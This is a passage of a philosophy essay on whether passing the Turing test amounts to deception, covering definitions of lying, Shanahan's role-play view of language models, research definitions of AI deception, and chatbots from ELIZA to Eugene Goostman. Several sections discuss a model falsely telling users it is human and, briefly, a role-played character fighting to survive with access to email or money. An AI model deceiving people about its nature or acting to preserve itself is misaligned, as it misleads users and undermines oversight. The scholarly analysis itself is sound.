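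A weaker version of Gonçalves's point is much easier to accept, namely that Turing did not think simple contrivances would get far. Jefferson had said that a machine might artificially signal feelings, "an easy contrivance". Turing took this phrase to cover devices such as a machine playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He then imagined an interrogator asking a sonnet-writing machine why it compared somebody to a summer's day and not to a winter's day. If the machine could keep giving sensible answers, he doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. So Turing relied on the interrogator to expose a script, and if the questioning was good enough, he didn't need a rule to exclude scripted machines.

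It is harder to settle whether the game was only a thought experiment. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his predictions would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats this as rhetoric, noting that Turing had just described two of his own paragraphs as "recitations tending to produce belief". Pantsar takes the test seriously as one that people can carry out, without trying to settle what Turing meant.

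Who is right matters little to the objection about deception, because even in a thought experiment we are still meant to infer a machine's intelligence from its success in misleading the interrogator. If that inference is bad when people run the game, it is no better when they imagine the game. Gonçalves's reading does give a good reason not to blame Turing for the contests that later used his name.

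The remark about playful means is the best part of the defence. Turing certainly did not aim to build liars, but even in a playful setting, the machine does well only if the interrogator fails to identify it. Gonçalves calls player A "the deceiver", and he generalises Turing's question to whether A can imitate B "well enough to deceive player C". He still has to explain why Turing chose deception as the means.

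### Proudfoot's question

In 2013 Proudfoot asked, in a line that Pantsar quotes, "why base a criterion of intelligence on deception" when one could simply give the machine a series of tasks. The question is awkward for anyone who thinks that Turing identified intelligence with intelligent behaviour, because tasks would show what the machine can do without requiring an interrogator who might be mistaken.

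Proudfoot answers that Turing made intelligence depend partly on how people respond to the machine. Philosophers call a property of this kind response-dependent, and colour is the usual example. On one view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises Proudfoot's reading, a machine thinks if people playing the game react to it as a thinking thing. Unlike a list of tasks, the imitation game centres on an observer.

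The main evidence comes from the 1948 report, which ends with a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept". In its central passage, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing says that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. Turing had felt this temptation himself, and wrote that playing chess against a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

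On Proudfoot's reading, an interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human is wrong about what it is, but not necessarily wrong to respond to it as something that thinks. If thinking depends on that response, the interrogator may be right about the machine's intelligence.

Whether Turing held such a view is uncertain. The 1948 passage is about when we regard something as intelligent. Someone could accept it as psychology and still believe that whether a machine is intelligent doesn't depend on how we feel about it. Moor's view that success in the game is evidence of thinking also explains the purpose of the game, without making intelligence depend on anyone's reaction.

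A response-dependent view also has to say whose response counts. If any response counts, a crude chatbot that impresses one credulous person is intelligent. Proudfoot can reply that only responses in the unrestricted game count, just as only an object's appearance in normal light counts for its colour. Turing also wanted more than one judge. Kabbach argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a statistical abstraction that combines many people's judgements, so one gullible judge would not decide the result. But this does not help if most people are gullible in the same way.

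Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. Gonçalves suggests that he thought experts would be biased against the machine, since people who can explain a machine's behaviour tend to deny that it is intelligent. This is a fair reason to exclude them, but an expert may also be the only juror who recognises a simple trick, so a test without experts is easier for a machine that relies on tricks.

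### Why hide the witnesses at all

Some of the concealment has a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. It keeps the interrogator's expectations from influencing the judgement, just as the people who assess patients in a blind drug trial aren't told who received the drug. Gonçalves calls the imitation game a blind test in passing, and the comparison is a good one. If the interrogator could see a cabinet full of valves, many of the machine's answers would seem less clever than the same answers from a person.

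Turing had to worry about two kinds of bias. One was the influence of physical differences that have nothing to do with thinking. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it up in artificial flesh, and in the 1952 broadcast he dismissed the brain's "consistency of cold porridge" as equally irrelevant. The other was prejudice against machinery. Turing noticed that describing how a machine might do something rarely impressed his critics, who thought that the method, whatever it was, must be mechanical and therefore "really rather base". Hiding the machine makes people judge its answers before they know how it produced them.

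Hiding the machine still leaves some bias. In the version with a jury, Turing saw a risk that jurors would call every player a machine "without proper consideration". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that they might do this to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Since the jury sometimes faces a real man, a juror who always said "machine" would sometimes be wrong.

The comparison with a blind trial is imperfect. The assessor in a drug trial reports how the patients are doing and isn't trying to guess who had the drug, whereas the interrogator in Turing's game is trying to guess which witness is the machine. Blinding explains why the witnesses sit in another room and type their answers, but not why one of them should give a wrong answer on purpose.

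In a drug trial, side effects may reveal which patients took the drug, so researchers sometimes give the other patients a pill with similar side effects. The pauses and wrong sums Turing described can disguise a machine in the same way. An interrogator would immediately recognise a machine that added five-figure numbers instantly, and could ignore everything else it said. Fast arithmetic is no sign of stupidity, so hiding it keeps an irrelevant difference from deciding the result.

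This seems the best justification for the pretence Turing describes, and it probably also covers a false answer to "Are you a computer?" It doesn't cover tricks that hide a failure to understand the question, since the interrogator needs to find such failures. Turing never made this distinction, and it would be hard to enforce. When the witness says it never could write poetry, the interrogator can't tell whether it is hiding the fact that it is a machine or its inability to write a sonnet.

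## Lying, deceiving and playing a part

A machine that could write a sonnet in a second, but tells the interrogator it never could write poetry, has said something false in order to mislead. A defender of the imitation game can reply that this is no more dishonest than an actor's lines, since the interrogator has agreed to play and knows that one witness is pretending. The defender is then disputing premise 2 of the objection, that passing for human is deception. How far the reply succeeds depends on what deception is and whether it differs from lying.

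### Withholding, deceiving and lying

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports an argument that withholding information is not deception, because it keeps a person ignorant without causing a false belief. An example is hiding part of a newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake.

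This affects how we describe a machine that reaches a 50% win rate because the interrogators are only guessing. They don't know which witness is human, but they needn't believe anything false about it, so on the traditional definition the machine hasn't deceived them. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would say it has, because they count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception. If the interrogators are convinced that the machine is the human, it has deceived them on either view.

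Lying requires words, or a conventional equivalent such as a nod, but people can also deceive by packing a bag as though for a holiday, wearing a wedding ring when they aren't married, or faking an accent. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The liar need not succeed, and the statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner has lied to the guards without deceiving them about the hiding place.

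People can also deceive without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A thief can also deceive through irony, by answering "Yeah, right, of course I did" in a tone that makes a confession sound like a denial. A machine could do the same by typing "yes, beep boop" when the interrogator asks whether it is a computer. The answer is true, but she may well take the machine for a sarcastic human.

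Much of the pretence in a Turing test involves no false statement. A pause before a sum, a spelling mistake and a fondness for slang don't state anything, so, like a fake accent, they can't be lies. They may still mislead the interrogator more than any explicit claim does. Either witness can type "I'm human", so that claim is almost useless as evidence, and the interrogator has to judge by everything else. Levesque and colleagues may therefore be right that the pretence is "not really lying", but premise 2 is about deception, which doesn't require lying.

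### Pretending and bluffing

The machine has to pretend to be a person, but there is more than one way to pretend. In *Pretending* (1958), the philosopher J. L. Austin emphasised the kind that hides something. In one of his examples, a man cleans the windows of a house while noting the valuables inside. He really is cleaning the windows, but in a sense he is only pretending to, because the cleaning disguises what he is up to. A machine that imitates a person to hide that it is a machine is pretending in much the same way.

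In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), John Searle distinguished pretending that is meant to deceive from pretending that is not. Someone who pretends to be Richard Nixon to get past the White House guards is trying to deceive them, but someone who pretends to be Nixon in a game of charades isn't trying to deceive anyone. Searle used the second kind of pretending to explain fiction. A person who asserts something ordinarily takes on a commitment to its truth. A novelist only pretends to assert things, under conventions that suspend this commitment, and so isn't lying.

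The imitation game resembles both of Searle's examples. Like charades, it is a game whose players know the rules. But a charades player wants the others to guess correctly, whereas the machine, like the man at the White House gate, has to pass for the real thing.

Poker players are in a similar position. *The Moral Poker Face* describes bluffing as a type of deception that poker permits and sometimes requires. It says that poker players know bluffing is part of the game, but that people in everyday life have no such knowledge. In *What is Lying?*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2009) points out that a very large bet on a weak hand isn't a lie, because the player hasn't stated anything. But if an opponent folds because she now believes the hand is strong, the player has deceived her, even though she knew he might be bluffing.

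A person who is on guard can still be lied to and deceived. Fallis notes that someone who lies to a suspicious listener may hope only to make her somewhat more confident of a falsehood. An interrogator may start by thinking that each witness is equally likely to be the human and end up 80% sure that the machine is, while remaining suspicious of both.

### When a false statement is not a lie

An actor playing Hamlet says that he is the Prince of Denmark, and nobody thinks he is lying. Under the traditional definition of lying, he isn't, because he doesn't want the audience to believe him. Fallis looks for another explanation, because he thinks people can lie without intending to deceive.

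In a case from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student has plagiarised and knows that the dean knows it. But the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so the student denies everything. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. Krstic (2021) reports in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* that defenders of the traditional definition of lying soon disputed that such cases refute it.

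Fallis's own definition of lying relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation, "Do not say what you believe to be false". On this definition, a person lies by stating something he believes to be false while believing that the rule is in force. The rule does not apply during a stage performance, or when a speaker winks after an outrageous claim. The student gives the dean no such signal, so the rule applies and the denial is a lie.

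The table shows how both definitions apply to six cases, assuming for now that a machine can have beliefs and intentions. In Werewolf, a hidden-role party game, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others, the villagers, try to identify them by talking.

| Case | Aims to create a false belief? | A lie on the traditional definition? | A lie on Fallis's 2009 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
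| An actor says "I am the Prince of Denmark" | No | No | No |
| A poker player bets heavily on a weak hand | Yes | No, because a bet is not a statement | No, for the same reason |
| A werewolf says "I'm a villager" | Yes | Yes | Only if the rule is still in force |
| An undercover officer tells a suspect "I'm a builder" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine witness tells a consenting interrogator "I'm human" | Yes | Yes | Only if the rule is still in force |
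| A machine says "I'm human" to a stranger who sincerely asks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on the undercover officer follows from what Fallis says about detectives who falsely tell a suspect that they have found his fingerprints on the murder weapon. Fallis thinks that a rule against false statements does apply to the detectives, but that they have a strong reason to break it, like a driver who speeds to get an injured friend to hospital. The rule seems to apply because a suspect who finds out can reasonably complain that the detectives lied to him, whereas a theatregoer who made the same complaint about Hamlet would seem crazy. The undercover officer's suspect can also complain, because he never agreed to take part in a pretence.

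The stranger does too. She asked because she didn't know what she was talking to and wanted to find out, and no game had suspended the rule. She also differs from people who use Amazon's Alexa, who know that it isn't a person and accept the voice as a convenience. Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, reports Simone Natale's distinction between attempts at fraud and "banal deception", such as the human-sounding voices of digital assistants.

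A speaker may also mistake the situation he is in. Fallis discusses a politician who mixes up two banquets and gives a humorous speech, with a made-up story about the President, to people who expect a serious one. Carson's intuition is that the politician isn't lying. He isn't lying under Fallis's definition either, because he believes he is joking. A language model with a persona prompt could make a similar mistake, since its input may look much the same whether it comes from a volunteer playing the game or an unsuspecting customer. If the model took the customer for a player, its "I'm human" would not be a lie under this definition. But the customer would still believe the falsehood, and she could fairly complain to whoever deployed the model.

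### What the interrogator has agreed to

The case in Fallis's article that most resembles the imitation game is the television show *Liar's Club*, which he discusses in a footnote. Celebrities passed around an unusual object and gave bizarre explanations of its purpose, and the contestants had to guess which celebrity wasn't lying. Fallis says the celebrities in effect had permission to break the rule against false statements. He thinks it would be crazy for the contestants to complain, but adds that they "have also been lied to".

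A defender of the game who appeals to role-play can therefore claim that the game, like a play, suspends the rule against false statements, so the machine's denial isn't a lie. Or she can say that the rule still applies but the machine has permission to break it, so the denial is a lie that nobody can reasonably resent. Fallis's remarks about *Liar's Club* favour the second reply.

The role of the human witness also supports the view that the machine is deceiving the interrogator rather than playing a part. In a play, none of the actors has to follow the rule of saying only what they believe, and the audience knows this. In the imitation game, the human witness has no reason to lie, so the interrogator has to treat every answer as possibly sincere. The machine's account of its childhood misleads her only because it resembles what a sincere witness would say.

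The machine is less likely to count as lying under definitions based on trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carson holds that a liar guarantees, at least implicitly, that what he says is true. In his example, two hardened negotiators routinely misstate how far they will go, and each knows that the other does so. Neither is lying about his price, because neither guarantees that what he says about it is true. An interrogator who knows that one witness will falsely claim to be human has no guarantee either. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius would probably agree that the machine isn't lying. He thought that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that someone who expressly consents to hear untruths gives up this right. This fits the interrogator a little awkwardly, since her task is to judge.

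Fallis later revised his definition in *Lying as a Violation of Grice's First Maxim of Quality*, after critics produced statements that it wrongly counted as lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two revised versions, one in which the liar intends to communicate something false and another in which he intends to violate the norm against doing so. The machine witness may be lying under the first version but not the second, because it tries to communicate a falsehood but cannot violate the norm if the game has suspended it.

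These disagreements are about lying. The same entry's definitions of deceiving concern the effect on the hearer's beliefs and how the deceiver causes it, and none makes an exception for a hearer who has consented. On these definitions, a consenting hearer can still be deceived, just as a boxer who has agreed to take punches can still be hit, even though his opponent commits no assault.

The comparison with an actor fails because the audience has no false belief about who the actor is when the play is over. An interrogator who has picked the machine with any confidence believes that it is a person, at least until somebody tells her otherwise, and the machine was playing to produce that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an actor more like the machine, who delivers a line about his life being too short, intending the audience to believe that he is really dying. Philosophers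 disagree about whether he has lied, but if the audience believes it, he has deceived them.

So the reply answers the charge that the game is dishonest. It also helps with the truthful machine that loses because it won't pretend. Honest people play Werewolf without becoming liars, and a scrupulous machine that understood the rules could see its own part in the same way. Intelligent machines would then have less reason to refuse on moral grounds, though their developers might still forbid them to claim to be human in any setting.

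But the reply doesn't show that the game measures something other than deceptive skill. A poker tournament partly measures how well people bluff, however honourable they are, and a Turing test may partly measure skill at deception in the same way. Premise 2 is false if "deception" implies dishonesty, but the argument about intelligence doesn't depend on that implication.

The reply also covers only interrogators who know that a machine is taking part. In Pantsar's proposed test, the members of the online community don't know that they are testing anything. They haven't agreed to anything, so a machine that told them it was human would be in the same position as the one that answers the stranger. His test is meant to rely less on deception, but this lie would be harder to excuse than one told in Turing's test.

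### Whether a language model can lie

So far we have assumed that the machine has beliefs and intentions. Both definitions in the table require them, because a liar must believe that what he says is false. On Chisholm and Feehan's analysis, even making a statement requires an intention about what the hearer will believe. Fallis mentions a scene in *Star Wars* in which a Jedi makes a soldier say that some droids are not the ones he is looking for. Whatever the soldier believes, he isn't lying, because he doesn't make the statement intentionally. A sceptic may say that a language model continuing a persona prompt is even further from lying than the soldier, because it has no mind.

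In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend thinking of a conversational model as playing a character, so that we can talk about it without treating it as a human mind. A persona prompt describes the character, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. We can then say that the character believes or wants something, much as we say that Hamlet wants revenge without supposing that the actor does.

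They also use the game of twenty questions to illustrate an important difference between the model and an actor. A person playing the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can give consistent answers without having settled on any object. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then goes back one step and asks again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it chooses its words partly at random. Similarly, the model need not have settled on one character. Several characters may fit the conversation so far, and each new answer rules some out.

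On their account, a model can produce a falsehood by making something up, by repeating something false or outdated from its training (the nearest it comes to an honest mistake), or by playing a character who deceives on purpose. Generating the answer several times helps to tell these apart, because invented details tend to change between attempts, while falsehoods learnt in training tend to stay the same.

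In a Turing test, the account oddly implies that whether a character has lied to the interrogator depends on instructions she never sees. If the persona prompt describes a nineteen-year-old student from Leeds and doesn't mention machines, the character truthfully answers "yes" when the interrogator asks whether the witness is human. If the prompt instead says that an AI system has to convince a judge that it is human, the character is a machine trying to pass as human, and its "yes" is a lie within the story too. The interrogator reads the same answer in both cases and makes the same mistake.

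In the first case, the interrogator has a false belief, and the person who wrote the prompt may have deceived her through the language model. That person knew that the witness was a machine and wanted her to think otherwise. People often deceive through things that have no minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who puts a fake rabbit in her neighbour's garden so that the neighbour will believe she has seen a rabbit. It also notes that people can lie to other people through a machine, for instance by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine.

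If so, premise 2 doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. But we then learn less about the machine from a pass, because the experimenter supplied the intention to deceive and perhaps some of the skill. The more the machine had to work out for itself, the more of the skill is its own. For example, an experimenter can prompt a model to be a student from Leeds, but can't anticipate every question about what the student did last weekend.

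Describing a model as playing a part doesn't prove that it has no beliefs or intentions of its own. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that playing a part can have real consequences. A system that plays a character determined to survive, and that can send emails or spend money, could do as much harm as a person really fighting to survive. One could reasonably ask what more the system would need to have the intention itself.

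Gonçalves accepts that current language models can pass the Turing test, but denies that this shows they are capable of "conscious impersonation and deception". In his view, the test starts as a challenge to the machine to deceive but becomes a question of whether the interrogator can tell the difference. If he is right, a machine could pass without consciously deceiving anyone, so the critics are wrong to call such machines skilled deceivers.

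### Deception without beliefs or intentions

Some people who study the harm that AI systems might do define deception by what a system does, so that they don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on whether it has beliefs. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some result other than telling the truth. They don't require the system literally to have beliefs or goals. Smith's (2004) definition of lying, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is even broader and counts any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to keep the truth from them.

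A machine that researchers have prompted to win a Turing test fits these definitions. Its humanlike slips regularly lead interrogators to the wrong verdict, and the researchers chose the prompt for that reason. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because its training text was wrong does not fit Park and colleagues' definition, since the error doesn't help to achieve anything. The definition therefore separates deception from error without referring to what goes on inside the machine.

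One criticism of such definitions is that they are too broad. Smith's covers someone who merely keeps quiet, and would also cover a bird that feigns injury. Many philosophers insist that nobody can deceive by accident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not. In their terms, a chatbot without intentions can mislead its users but can't deceive them, though its designers can. The distinction matters because calling a program deceptive suggests that it is plotting something, and the people responsible may be glad to have the blame fall on the program.

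Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, try to keep belief and intention in the definition of deception but identify them by behaviour. Roughly, a system believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true. It intends a result if the result helps to explain its choice, so that it might have chosen differently had the result been certain anyway. A system deceives when it intentionally causes another agent to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself.

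This suggests an experiment in which researchers tell a model taking a Turing test that the interrogator has already made a final decision in its favour, then see whether it keeps making spelling mistakes. If it stopped, that would be some evidence that it had been making them to influence the verdict. Mistakes that continued might just be part of the character's style. A sceptic could still object that a chess program intends, in this thin sense, to trap its opponent's bishop, though nobody thinks it has a mind.

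Critics of the imitation game face a difficulty under either definition of deception. If deceiving someone requires knowing the truth, judging what she believes and planning how to change it, then a machine that can do this throughout a long conversation already has a good deal of what people mean by intelligence, and can hardly be the unintelligent deceiver that premise 3 requires. If deceiving is only behaviour that produces false beliefs, unintelligent deceivers are easy to find, but critics would then have to show that something equally mindless can keep deceiving an interrogator who is free to ask whatever she likes.

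## Whether impersonation can succeed without intelligence

Since the 1960s, several simple programs have persuaded some people that they were human, although hardly anyone who knew how the programs worked thought they were intelligent. These programs are the main evidence that an unintelligent machine can be good at impersonation. But most of the people they fooled either had no reason to be suspicious or couldn't ask whatever they liked.

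### ELIZA's borrowed sentences

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that keeps up a typed conversation mainly by rearranging the user's words. The program searches each sentence for keywords, chooses the highest-ranked one and tries the patterns linked to it. One pattern fits any sentence in which "you" comes before "me". If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the program keeps "hate" and inserts it into a ready-made frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes a remark that would fit almost anything or returns to something the user said earlier.

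The program does the same thing whatever verb replaces "hate". Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to appear interested, he asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

The best-known script made ELIZA respond like a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can talk as if he knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient herself makes this assumption and credits her partner with knowledge and reasoning. The program only has to avoid spoiling that impression.

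Weizenbaum expected readers to stop admiring ELIZA as intelligent and regard it as a curiosity once he had explained how it worked. Gonçalves warns against a related habit, often called the AI effect, in which people decide that a task never needed intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Critics of the imitation game can still use ELIZA as an example, because there is a better reason than this habit for calling it unintelligent. ELIZA treats "hate" like any other verb, so it can't say whether hating somebody is worse than disliking them, and one direct question is enough to show this.

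ELIZA's users were not trying to find out what it was. Weizenbaum says it worked best when they were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment were trying to find out, and they judged ELIZA to be human only 22% of the time.

### PARRY's excuse

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford gave their program, PARRY, a character that could excuse much stranger replies. PARRY, which they first described in 1971, simulated a patient with paranoia. It classified each remark as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and adjusted three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. "You are mentally ill" counted as an insult and raised anger, while a threat of electric shocks raised fear. The program then chose a reply from prepared lists. If it recognised nothing in the remark, it could ask what the interviewer meant, continue with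 its own topic or start another.

Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, had eight psychiatrists interview a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview was with a program, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf then tried 100 members of a professional society for computing, in case people who knew about programs would do better. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both groups might as well have tossed a coin. (History of Information gives 48% as the psychiatrists' score, but that was the computer scientists'.)

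Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) reproduces several comments that the interviewers spoke into a tape recorder as they worked, and these help to explain the result. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY answered that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. When PARRY replied "Shouldn't I be?" to the question "How do you mean?", he remarked that the question hadn't worked too well, and so seems to have blamed himself for the program's mistake.

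The interviewers in the experiment didn't know that either patient might be a program. Colby and Hilf say they withheld this to avoid irrelevant questions. An assistant also corrected the interviewers' spelling before their messages reached PARRY. The judges who knew about the program could only read the interviews and couldn't ask questions of their own. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

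PARRY is good evidence that a program can imitate one kind of person in one kind of interview without intelligence. Colby's team chose a kind of person whose conversation may go wrong in much the same ways as a bad program's.

### Whimsy at the Loebner Prize

The judges in the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, knew they were looking for machines. A committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett planned the event. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), by a computer scientist who refereed the contest, reports that the committee believed no program had the slightest chance in an unrestricted test. The committee therefore gave each witness a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

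Ten judges with no special knowledge of computers talked to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. Five judges classified the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". When a judge said that it had been a long day and he was ready for some fun, the program used ELIZA's method and asked why he needed to tell it that he thought he was ready for some fun, then added a long groan. Such a reply would count as a failure in a conversation about burgundy wines, another program's topic, but a whimsical speaker can say anything. Shieber called this trick "PARRY's finesse".

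After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested repeating a question several times. The rules didn't allow the judges to do either.

The scoring may also have helped the programs a little. Equipment failures had removed two of the four human witnesses, and the judges knew that at least two witnesses were human. Any judge who took a person for a machine therefore had to take a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced only two of the mistakes. Three judges did take a human witness, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. She answered questions on Shakespeare, and at least one of those judges thought no human could know so much about him.

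Shieber compared the contest to an imagined annual prize for human-powered flight in the time of Leonardo da Vinci. The first winner puts large springs on his shoes. Because the next contest is only a year away, everybody else builds bigger springs, and nobody has time to invent the wing. In the real contest, Weintraub won again in 1992 with his earlier strategy.

The organisers later lifted the restrictions, and from 1995 judges could ask trick questions and type gibberish, but simple methods still won. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, then wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes his verdict that the imitation game "relies solely on the ability to fool people", which can be very easy.

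Hutchens knew how to win the smaller annual prize, but it went to whichever program the judges ranked as most human, even if it fooled none of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, transcripts from the decade before 2000 show that fairly simple questions easily exposed every entrant. The unrestricted contests are better evidence against premise 3 than for it, because they attracted programmers who were happy to cheat, and their programs still failed to pass as human.

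### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, a program that played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, has the most famous claim to have passed the test. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) records that the university organised the event with RoboLaw, a European project on the regulation of robotics, and held it at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Some papers wrongly place it at the Loebner Prize. Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and the organisers required more than 30% for a pass.

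There were 30 judges, so 33% means ten people. If one of them had decided differently, Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and missed the threshold. Ten out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. The judges could also call both witnesses human or say they were unsure, so 33% is not the share who chose Eugene over a human.

Eugene's maker, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, while his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". His nationality similarly excused flaws in his English. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the character was a way to mask odd responses, and Veselov, though proud of the character, described it in much the same way.

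Two of the organisers, Warwick and Shah, later published some of the conversations. In one, included in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), a judge who was a robotics expert asked Eugene six questions. Eugene gave its height, sex and age. When asked its weight, it said its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself. It declined to say what it was aware of or what its qualifications were. The judge decided that both Eugene and the man in the parallel conversation were human.

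Another judge said they lived in "a prison of abstractions". Eugene asked to hear more about Prison, saying it liked to learn about different places. A program that picks out keywords would do this, but the judge identified Eugene as a teenage boy who wasn't a native speaker of English. The two transcripts also share several phrases word for word, including "Oooh. Anything else?" Anyone who read both would become suspicious at once, but a judge who saw only one, for five minutes and while holding a second conversation, had much less evidence.

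Because of a technical fault that day, the chatbot Cleverbot typed nothing while a judge wished it good day and asked whether no response was an answer. The judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah's scoring counts this as a failure to identify the machine, so they conclude that a machine could pass by saying nothing, or even with the power off. Decades earlier, Weizenbaum had mocked PARRY by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

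A silent machine does well only because the judges may answer "unsure". In Turing's game the interrogator has to pick one witness as the human, and if the other witness is chatting about television, silence is a poor strategy. Warwick and Shah deny that a pass shows humanlike intelligence, and say it shows only a capability in communication. So they too accept that Eugene passed without being intelligent. But they can show only that Eugene misled a third of a small group of judges, who spent an average of two and a half minutes with each witness. People who want to reject the test altogether need a program that can pass a much more demanding version of it.

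### Feigned injury and a table of replies

Philosophers have also looked for cases that don't depend on how good the judges were in a particular test. One is Pantsar's example of birds that feign injury. If the display is pure instinct, natural selection has shaped it to fool predators, and the birds need not understand anything about it.

Piping plovers, which feign injury to lure intruders from their nests, adjust the act to the intruder. When the biologist Carolyn Ristau sent people towards the nests, the birds usually moved in a direction that would take the intruder away from the eggs. They also looked back, and reacted more strongly to people who had behaved threateningly before. Many readers of her work have credited the birds with a little more intelligence for this. That weakens the birds as an example of deception without intelligence, because the more a deceiver adjusts its performance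 to the audience, the harder it is to call the performance mindless.

Ned Block's example, from his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, removes this difficulty. A team of clever programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, and a machine stores them all. When the interrogator types her first remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with exactly those words and prints the reply that comes next. After each later remark, it searches for a conversation that begins with everything the two of them have typed so far, until the hour is over.

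Ned Block imagined a machine that produces its answers only by matching strings of letters. The answers would be as good as the programmers could make them, and no line of questioning would expose the machine, because the programmers would have prepared replies to every one. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, which no conversation can settle.

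Defenders of the test argue that nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose an interrogator has only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn. A conversation in which she speaks 20 times can then go 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different ways, and the machine needs a reply for each. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. The computer that Turing imagined for the year 2000, with its billion binary digits, could store about two million replies of sixty characters, enough for her first two remarks but not her third.

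One way to answer Block is therefore to limit the program's size. Shieber (2004), introducing an anthology on the test, describes Dowe and Hájek's proposal to require that a program be small relative to its performance. A program far too small to store all its answers must work them out somehow. Block could still say that it may do so unintelligently, but he would need a new example to show this.

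The chatbots got around the shortage of storage space by using replies that each fit thousands of remarks. For example, "Tell me more about" can be followed by nearly any noun from the user's sentence. Such replies work only while the interrogator asks questions that a vague answer would satisfy.

### Turing's oral examination

Turing's own example of good questioning leaves hardly any room for vague answers. In his reply to Jefferson, he imagined an examiner questioning a witness about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then proposes "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

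The examiner now asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful old gentleman in Dickens's novel, reminds the witness of Christmas. The witness says he does, in a way. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and says Mr Pickwick surely wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

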